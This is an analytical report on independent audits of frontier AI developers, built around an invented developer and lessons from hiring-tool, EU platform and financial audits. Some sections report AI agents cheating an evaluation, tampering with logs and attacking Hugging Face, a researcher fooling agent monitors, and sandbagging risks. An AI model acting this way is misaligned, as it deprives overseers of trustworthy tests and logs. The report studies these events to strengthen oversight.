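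The evaluators with the most relevant experience depend on developers for model access as well as fees. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to The Next Web, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

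This does not show that METR was lenient with OpenAI, but California will have to decide whether an auditor that needs free computing from a developer is independent of that developer. Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether an applicant has any "operational" dependence on the company it assesses. A strict reading could exclude some of the most capable evaluators unless someone else pays for their computing.

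The main obstacle to staffing audits is finding people who understand frontier models, know how to audit a company and do not depend on the developers, which recruit from the same small group of experts. The number of people needed is a lesser problem. If ten developers each needed a team of eight for four months, the work would come to 320 person-months, or about 27 people working full time for a year.

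Auditors also need agreed standards. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

The state will also incur costs, which the Government Operations Agency estimated at $5 million to $10 million a year for a 2025 draft of AB 1405, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The enacted law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If fifty auditors split the lower figure equally, each would owe $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small nonprofit might not, so California may have to subsidise the register or charge small auditors less.

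## What can an outside auditor verify in practice?

An outside auditor can check fairly reliably whether a developer's framework covers the required topics and, if the developer has kept good records, whether staff followed it. It is much harder to establish whether the developer's safeguards make a catastrophe less likely. In 2025 and 2026, a few outside reviewers examined internal evidence at leading developers and found errors, but the developers largely set the terms of those reviews.

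### Coverage, compliance and adequacy

An auditor could try to answer three questions about a framework, each harder than the last:

- **Coverage:** does the document address every topic that the law requires?
- **Compliance:** did the company do what it promised in the document?
- **Adequacy:** do the company's measures reduce the risk enough?

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether a framework and a company's implementation of it are good enough for the risks.

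Northfield AI, the invented developer of the earlier sections, promised a pathogen test. Staff run its 200 questions on the final model with safeguards off. If the model scores 120 or more, its filters must block at least 990 of 1,000 prohibited requests. The chief risk officer signs the release. Model A scored 126, its filters blocked 992 requests, and Northfield released it in March 2028.

To check coverage, the auditor compares the framework with the law's ten topics. Northfield's promise helps to cover capability thresholds, mitigations and review before release. The auditor needs the framework's full text and proof of its publication date. Outsiders can do most of this work from the published version. The auditor needs judgement mainly where the law requires detail, as New York's does.

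Compliance requires internal evidence:

| Part of the promise | Northfield's own evidence | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| A test of the final model | Test output that identifies the model file | Compare the file's hash with that of the released model |
| Safeguards off during the test | Configuration file | Repeat some questions with safeguards off |
| The score of 126 | Saved answers and score sheet | Mark the answers again, or repeat the test |
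| Filters that block at least 990 requests | Log of the second test | Send a fresh set of requests to the released system |
| Sign-off before release | Signed decision | Compare its date with the server log of the first customer's request |

Any one kind of evidence can mislead. Homewood and colleagues divide the evidence a reviewer might examine into four kinds: structural (such as organisation charts), procedural (such as approval emails), operational (such as staff interviews) and technical (such as system logs). At Northfield, the organisation chart would show that the company has a chief risk officer, and an email would show that she received Model A's scores. But one of her staff might say in an interview that she signs documents without opening them.

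Employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or stand to gain financially from a release. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, anonymous surveys and strong whistleblower protections.

An auditor will often have to sample. Suppose a developer makes 30 decisions about capability thresholds in a year and breaks its framework once. An auditor who checks ten decisions at random has a one-in-three chance of finding the breach. With three breaches, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 72%. An audit of this size will probably expose a careless company but could easily miss a single serious lapse, so the auditor should always check the riskiest releases rather than rely on random selection to include them.

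Repeating a test is a stronger check than reading about it, though the result needs careful interpretation. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, outside assessors can confirm a developer's own work, test its safety claims by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum explains that when assessors repeat tests, they mostly choose results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold.

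Model A's score of 126 is close to the threshold of 120, and a model does not always give the same answer to the same question. If Model A had an independent 63% chance of answering each question correctly, it would score below 120 on about one in six repeat runs. (The scores would vary less if the model reliably got some questions right and others wrong.) A second score of 118 would therefore not show that Northfield had falsely reported the first. Similarly, a model that scored 118 on its first run might have crossed the threshold on another, but Northfield's framework would have allowed its release without the stronger filters.

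None of this evidence shows whether 120 is the right threshold. To judge adequacy, a biologist would ask whether the questions test the practical steps where amateurs fail when they try to make a weapon, or only general knowledge of microbiology. Other experts would try to bypass the filters using their own methods.

A standard of blocking 990 requests out of 1,000 may be less strict than it sounds. If each rephrased request had a separate 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 200 versions would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. An auditor could confirm that Northfield met its standard without doing this calculation. Whether the answer led to a weapon would depend on equipment, skill and luck, which no test of the model measures. A finding on adequacy will therefore usually rest on expert judgement.

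### How much assurance can an audit give?

The Illinois Act does not specify how sure an auditor must be of a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on one.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What could still escape notice | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through an interface; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
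| 2, moderate | Months | Detailed safety documents, decision records, samples of logs, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, and the inner workings of all models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

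At level 1, Northfield's auditor would mostly accept the company's word that staff ran the test before release. At level 2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the tests and check that the model it examined was the one customers use. At level 3, the auditor could watch the chief risk officer make her decision. At level 4, the auditor would look for any model that Northfield had not disclosed.

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would become achievable by the middle of the year. They considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible for now.

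The proposal covers more than the Illinois audit, because auditors would evaluate a company's practices against industry standards as well as the company's own promises. Illinois's required assessment of internal controls seems to call for something like level 2, since an auditor can hardly judge from signed statements alone how a company empowers its senior staff. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue and also take up staff time.

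The people who propose these audits have a stake in them. Brundage leads AVERI, an organisation that launched in January 2026 and endorsed the Illinois bill. Several of his co-authors work for evaluators that could be hired to do audits. Five people, including Brundage and Homewood, worked on both papers, so the papers are not independent support for the idea.

#### When a correct finding misleads

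An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. At Northfield it could happen in several ways:

- The auditor tests the public version of Model A but not a version for one large customer, which has weaker filters.
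- The auditor tests the filters in April, and staff loosen them in May.
- Model A refuses a dangerous question, but a user splits it into harmless-looking parts, asks them in separate conversations and combines the answers.
- Northfield protects its public service well, but a thief copies the model's weights from a research server and runs the model without any filters.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically once a key assumption no longer holds. An Illinois auditor could adopt part of this by asking for a list of every version of every frontier model in use and dating its findings on each version.

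### What outside reviewers have managed

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary user, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers often left the evaluation methods out of their published accounts and sometimes did not name the evaluators.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has gone further than most outside auditors. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that two Anthropic models were very unlikely to take autonomous actions that contribute to a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits.

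METR did a similar review for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026. It saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Anthropic sent a revised report partway through the review, and METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and explained how they differ.

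#### One missing answer in sixteen

METR's next review found an error that no reader of the published report could have confirmed. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

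Five of the employees first gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in correspondence that one of the five never answered the question directly, so fifteen employees had put the chance below 50% and one had not given a usable answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. METR (2026) still advises readers to start with its original review, which assessed the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

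METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had assessed the risk and published the result would probably have found full compliance.

METR delivered its final versions on 27 April, just over seven weeks after the official review began on 6 March. The findings do not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. The same problem will be larger for a yearly audit, because many of its findings will concern models the developer has already replaced.

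#### Inside the companies

A METR researcher also directly tested one of Anthropic's safeguards, the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how the researcher spent weeks inside the company, acting in place of an AI model and trying to evade the monitoring. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors. But METR concluded that current models would find this very hard to do, because monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. This test comes closer to checking adequacy than any review of documents, although it covers only one safeguard at one company.

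Reviewers have also compared companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, none of the companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement gives readers some protection without revealing the companies' secrets, but Illinois does not require auditors to make one.

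METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was shorter. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the agents had behaved and why. They traced how agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated and cooperated, which outsiders could not have done in as much detail from Hugging Face's side alone.

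*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which it describes as the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. Investigators who accept a company's choice of dates cannot say much about what happened outside them. An audit in Illinois could have the same limitation if the developer negotiated a short audit period.

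#### Who controls the review?

In each of these cases the developer could have refused. Anthropic could also have stopped METR from publishing its review of the automated research section. It did not do so or redact anything, but METR wants future agreements to let developers redact only sensitive information, not block publication. The Illinois Act is stronger on this point because it requires a developer to publish a summary of its auditor's findings, even if they are unfavorable.

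Voluntary reviews may also not happen. As of thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its right to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates US plane crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants something more modest, with companies logging such incidents systematically and independent researchers investigating the most serious ones or at least reviewing the company's investigation.

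### Are there any standards to audit against?

NetChoice, a trade group that opposed the Illinois bill, objects that there are no settled standards for auditing frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's report supports part of this objection. The field has no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance in general as still fragmented and largely ad hoc.

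Auditors already have standards for examining things other than financial accounts. The international standard ISAE 3000, for example, covers how to plan such an engagement, gather evidence and word a conclusion with limited or reasonable assurance. Companies also hire outside auditors to certify them under ISO 27001 for information security, as Anthropic does, and under ISO 42001 for managing AI.

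However, these standards do not define a safe model. An ISO 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, not whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon. ISAE 3000 requires criteria precise enough for different auditors to reach reasonably consistent conclusions, but does not supply them. Northfield's promise to test every model against a threshold of 120 would be precise enough, but a promise to test "as appropriate" would not. NetChoice's objection is therefore weak where a framework is specific and much stronger where it is vague. It is strongest where auditors must judge adequacy, which Illinois does not require them to do.

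Homewood and colleagues propose a way to make vague commitments easier to audit. Before the review, the company breaks each commitment into objectives and then into controls, which are specific actions that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For example, if a company commits to keeping its safety argument for a model accurate after release, the controls might include assigning two named people to monitor it and reviewing possible threats every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls for each objective.

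Auditing a company against specific controls costs more than grading its framework directly, and rigid controls may stop the company from responding to new risks. The company could also write controls that are easier to meet than its original promise. An auditor should therefore first check that meeting all the controls would fulfill the promise.

Better standards are slowly being developed. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype method for assessing both a company's processes and its results. Nine countries and the European Union are trying to build internationally recognised ways of measuring advanced AI, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

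### Access, secrecy and expertise

Developers have a security reason to limit what auditors see. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. An auditor who works for several developers would also be an attractive target for anyone trying to steal those developers' secrets.

Other industries manage this risk without giving up outside review. Companies negotiating a merger let selected people read sensitive files in isolated "clean rooms". Developers could similarly require auditors to use monitored on-site computers, record which files they open, and divide the work so that no one person sees everything. Measures like these suit documents and records, which make up most of the evidence for compliance.

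Access to the models themselves is harder to arrange. One approach is to use a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip where an evaluator can run tests without seeing the model's weights and the developer cannot see the tests. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

Google DeepMind and AVERI have since run a pilot in which the developer cannot see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Hiding the prompts guards against the developer training a model to pass the tests. Google DeepMind's researchers expect hidden prompts to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

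Financial auditors qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, when a client withholds important evidence. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. If Northfield would not show its auditor the filter test, the auditor could report that it found no evidence that Northfield kept its promise. The prospect of such a report might persuade Northfield to cooperate more readily than an argument about what is "reasonably necessary" under the statute.

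Few organisations have both the technical and the auditing skills for this work, so Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a large accounting firm with an evaluator such as METR. This would complicate contracts and create some confusion over who is responsible for a mistake. Requiring one lead auditor to sign the report, as Illinois does, reduces this confusion.

### Tests that measure poorly

An auditor can confirm that Northfield ran its test and still learn little about the danger, because the test may not measure what it is supposed to. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, describes such tests as "notoriously difficult" to construct reliably. According to the Frontier Model Forum, small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's results, and a hacking contest may measure skill at puzzles more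 than the ability to attack a real system.

Anthropic's survey shows how this can affect an important decision. The lowest probability employees could choose for the key question was "<50%", so someone who saw a 1% chance that the model could replace a researcher had to give the same answer as someone who saw a 45% chance. Anthropic stated in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to help rule the threshold in or out, and it included a table of questions about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing could have encouraged reassuring answers. METR also noted that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, though METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed them hard.

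METR suggested inexpensive improvements:

- let employees enter any percentage;
- use neutral wording;
- survey more people;
- record how long each person had used the model.

It also recommended tracking measures that might reveal faster AI progress earlier, such as how efficiently the company's training methods use computing power.

An auditor can also compare different kinds of evidence, as METR did. If a test, an attack by outside experts and months of real use all suggest that a model is harmless, they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. But evidence from real use exists only after release, and it is a poor guide to rare disasters. For Model A, Northfield's auditor could examine test and attack results from before the release and evidence of real use from after it, and should state which evidence supports each conclusion.

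### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test can fail if the model detects that it is being tested. The Hugging Face incident is strong recent evidence that AI agents can exploit a test once they learn how it is scored. Greenblatt reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on OpenAI's evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats and tried to tamper with logs. noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, adds that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake.

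Those agents were trying to raise their scores. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a model might instead score low on purpose so that its developer considers it safe, which is known as sandbagging. The incident shows that models can study how a test works and act on what they learn, which sandbagging would also require, but it does not show that any model sandbagged.

The incident also weakens some of the evidence in Northfield's audit trail. System logs are good evidence when an employee might be forgetful or dishonest, but they are less reliable if the model can write to them. Northfield should store its test output where neither the model nor the biosecurity team can change it, and the auditor should verify this before relying on the logs.

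Brundage and colleagues propose that level 2 auditors look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal workings, which requires far more access than most evaluators have had. Auditors can also read a model's notes and reasoning. METR's experiment at Anthropic suggests that this could reveal a plan that the model's actions alone would not, if the model writes its plans down.

An auditor could also check whether Model A behaves the same way when nobody appears to be testing it, by comparing its test answers with its answers to similar requests from real users. Northfield would have to remove names and private details from its customers' conversations and then show them to the auditor.

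## What happened when other laws required outside audits?

Many audit reports produced under earlier mandates missed problems that others later found. Examples include New York City's audits of hiring software, the European Union's audits of large online platforms and US financial audits before 2002. The three mandates differ in how precisely they specify what auditors must measure. New York City prescribed a formula and financial auditors follow detailed standards, but the European platform rules, like the frontier AI laws, leave their most important terms open to interpretation.

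### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from screening candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tools' use. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints, and penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

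The auditor must calculate an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although it might face a discrimination claim under federal law.

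*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined whether job seekers could find these audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for the audits of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because a tool falls under it only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can have different duties, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said it did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance",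 in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was never subject to it. Researchers also cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

This problem should be smaller under frontier AI laws, because they cover only a few well-known companies and New York requires the large ones to register. It could still arise with individual duties. If a developer changes its security practices but doesn't publish a new version of its framework, outsiders cannot tell whether it broke the 30-day rule or decided that the change was not material.

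Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for having no audit at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios they found were below 0.8. This may be because the tools were fair, or because employers with worse results kept them private.

#### What auditors did with the formula

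Auditors were inconsistent even when they used a defined metric, the impact ratio. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, because it divides a group's rate by the rate of the most selected group. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

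The data were often poor too. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some of the applicants. If all of these applicants belonged to a single group, 70% of the reported ratios could actually have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Some auditors did not use real applicants and tested the formula on randomly generated scores.

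Several employers or auditors replaced the 2023 report with the 2024 one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared unless someone had saved a copy. The city keeps no public collection of the reports. Illinois partly avoids this problem because two state offices will receive a copy of each frontier AI audit.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Illinois also leaves much of this to auditors, and it gives them no formula. Two auditors examining Northfield AI, the invented developer from the earlier sections, could therefore differ more than the auditors in New York did.

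#### One problem or seventeen?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

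Both teams read the same public documents, so lack of access does not explain why the department missed the problems. The Comptroller found that the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, though their firm sells these audits and would benefit from it.

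Illinois officials could make the same mistake with frontier AI audits. A redacted report on a developer's safety tests will be harder to read than a table of hiring ratios, and the attorney general's staff will need technical help to notice what is missing from it.

### Europe's audits of very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a closer precedent, because it also requires companies to assess and reduce broadly defined risks. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks their compliance with the Act, including the duty to manage "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children.

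The auditor must give a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion, according to the text of the Act quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable. The conclusions must carry "a reasonable level of assurance", as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes, whereas Illinois does not specify a level. Companies publish the audit and a second report on how they responded to it. The European Commission supervises them and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

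The third round of reports came out in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as long and often hard to understand. Its publisher has built a searchable library to help readers compare them.

#### Most platforms failed overall but passed on most duties

The accounting firm KPMG, which audits TikTok under the Digital Services Act (DSA), compared the first two rounds of audits in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

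| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Many platforms received a negative overall opinion because failing only a few duties can be enough for one. Negative opinions on individual duties fell by nearly half, which may reflect real improvement. But the percentages for individual duties exclude those on which auditors reached no conclusion, so a platform's record can look better if its auditor declines to judge the hardest questions.

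Auditors also used the labels differently. In 2025, the auditor of X, formerly Twitter, gave no negative opinion on any single duty but gave a negative opinion overall because the Commission had so many investigations open. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position, but their auditor gave no overall opinion. The audit report that Google (2025) published for Google Play uses "negative – except for" to mean partial compliance. Readers of the first Illinois audits may have similar trouble interpreting "substantially complied".

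The auditors found fault most readily where the duty was concrete. In 2025, 43% of the reports contained a negative opinion on the duty to give users timely decisions about the content they report and to explain how to challenge those decisions. An auditor can check this by looking at the date of a decision and whether the notice includes the explanation. X was the only service to receive negative opinions in the first round on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The other 18 services probably did not all handle these duties, the vaguest and newest part of the law, better than the simple notices.

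#### Auditors without a benchmark

KPMG attributes the many "positive with comments" opinions on systemic risk duties to the duties' broad and subjective wording, and calls for more guidance. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly limited themselves to procedure, checking whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risk and had linked each risk to a safeguard. Three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, instead of judging whether a particular feature should have had one.

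*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes similar caution in the audit of Facebook's other duties. The accounting firm EY was supposed to set out the criteria for its audit, but it copied the words of the Act and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had supplied them. Meta defined "timely" as 72 hours for one duty. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not provide opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel objects that an auditor who accepts the company's definitions checks whether the company complied with its own reading of the law.

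An accounting firm can reasonably answer that courts should interpret statutes, and that auditors who each made up their own definitions would reach inconsistent results. Audits have already been inconsistent, however. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors of eight platforms checked a rule on labelling commercial posts. The auditors interpreted the rule differently and tested it with different degrees of rigour, but they all concluded that the platform they audited had complied.

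Holznagel's account also weakens the case for requiring auditors of frontier AI developers to judge adequacy as well as compliance. EU rules already require auditors to analyse whether a platform's safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". But EY wrote in its YouTube audit that it expressed no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in theirs. The auditors had no agreed way to make the judgement the rules required, and they declined to make it.

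*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the auditors' methods. It examines the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors used ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard that AI auditors might also adopt. Its techniques include inspecting records, interviewing staff and watching a procedure. These work better for an approval process that is the same every day than for a video recommendation algorithm, which responds differently to each user.

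Platforms' explanations of their own systems can also be wrong. In research cited by Solarova and colleagues, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts, although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only compared the explanation with TikTok's documents might have approved it. The researchers propose that auditors create simulated users and observe what the algorithm shows them. An auditor of a frontier developer could similarly send requests to the model instead of relying on a description of its filters.

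#### What the companies did next

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on systemic risk. It found gaps in how X assessed its recommendations, advertising and content moderation. X also told FTI that it had assessed data-related risks separately, but did not produce that assessment.

According to Albert, X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission was still investigating, the law was uncertain and the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. X then hired a different auditor, BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. X was entitled to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require companies to do so periodically. Still, X had received the harshest report and switched to an auditor that left the hardest questions open, and an Illinois developer could do the same.

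BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to an industry group that advises auditors to refrain, in many cases, from judging compliance with a duty that the Commission is investigating. The group reasons that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds no basis for the practice in the Act. If the same firms audit frontier developers, they may take the same position whenever a state attorney general opens an investigation, which is when the public would most want their findings.

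In Facebook's first audit, EY gave no conclusion on several duties concerning how users report illegal content and complain about Facebook's decisions. The Commission later provisionally found that Meta's tools for both were inadequate. Meta disputed this but eventually agreed to change them. Punto Informatico's *DSA* reports that users will need at most two clicks to report illegal content, instead of between 11 and 20, which anyone could have counted on a phone.

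The Commission has also acted where no audit report was available. The online marketplace Temu had not published its first audit report by December 2025. In May 2026 the Commission fined it €200 million for failing to assess its risks properly, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes a €120 million fine on X in December 2025 for misleading users with its verification badges and for shortcomings in advertising transparency.

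The comparison with frontier AI is limited because outsiders can check a platform more easily than a frontier developer. Researchers, journalists and regulators can open a platform and see much of what its users see, so they can partly make up for a timid auditor. They cannot see how a developer tested an unreleased model or who approved its use inside the company, so a timid audit of a developer would leave more unchecked.

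### Financial audits before and after Enron

US companies that sell shares to the public have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. Until 2002 the accounting profession largely regulated itself. Its professional body wrote the auditing standards, and the large firms reviewed one another's work.

The collapse of Enron, an energy trading company, discredited this system. Enron had used many partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost Andersen far more than the audit fee. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as regulators began to investigate. Audit firms also took turns reviewing each other, which gave them little reason to be severe. Deloitte & Touche,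 another large firm, gave Andersen a clean report at about the time the Enron documents were being destroyed.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can fine or bar them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms that audit listed companies at least once every three years. Public companies and brokers fund the board through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

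Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still pay their own auditors, but executives have less control over them. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor. The audit firm may not sell the client certain other services, such as bookkeeping or financial systems design, and its lead partner on the audit must step aside after five years. Illinois has no equivalent of these three rules for frontier AI audits, although its ban on financial interests might cover some consulting work.

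Inspectors at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) still find many weak audits. The board reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The share fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% at the four largest US firms.

These rates overstate how common weak audits are, because inspectors choose many of the audits they review for their difficulty or risk. A deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence to know whether the company's accounts were right, not that they were wrong.

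It is discouraging that so many auditors fall short after two decades of inspection, with standards far more detailed than any in AI. But the public knows the rate only because someone inspects the auditors' files and publishes the results. The Illinois audits will have no such figure, because no state body will inspect them.

### Where the comparisons fail

| Audit | What the auditor measures against | Companies covered | Who checks the auditors' work |
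|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | A prescribed ratio | Unknown, because employers decide whether the law applies | City department, mainly after complaints |
| Digital Services Act | Broad legal duties, often as the company defines them | 23 services with published audits in 2025 | European Commission, mostly through its own investigations of platforms |
| US financial audits | Detailed accounting and auditing standards | Thousands | PCAOB |
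| Illinois, from 2028 | The Act and the developer's own framework | Probably about a dozen at most | No state body |

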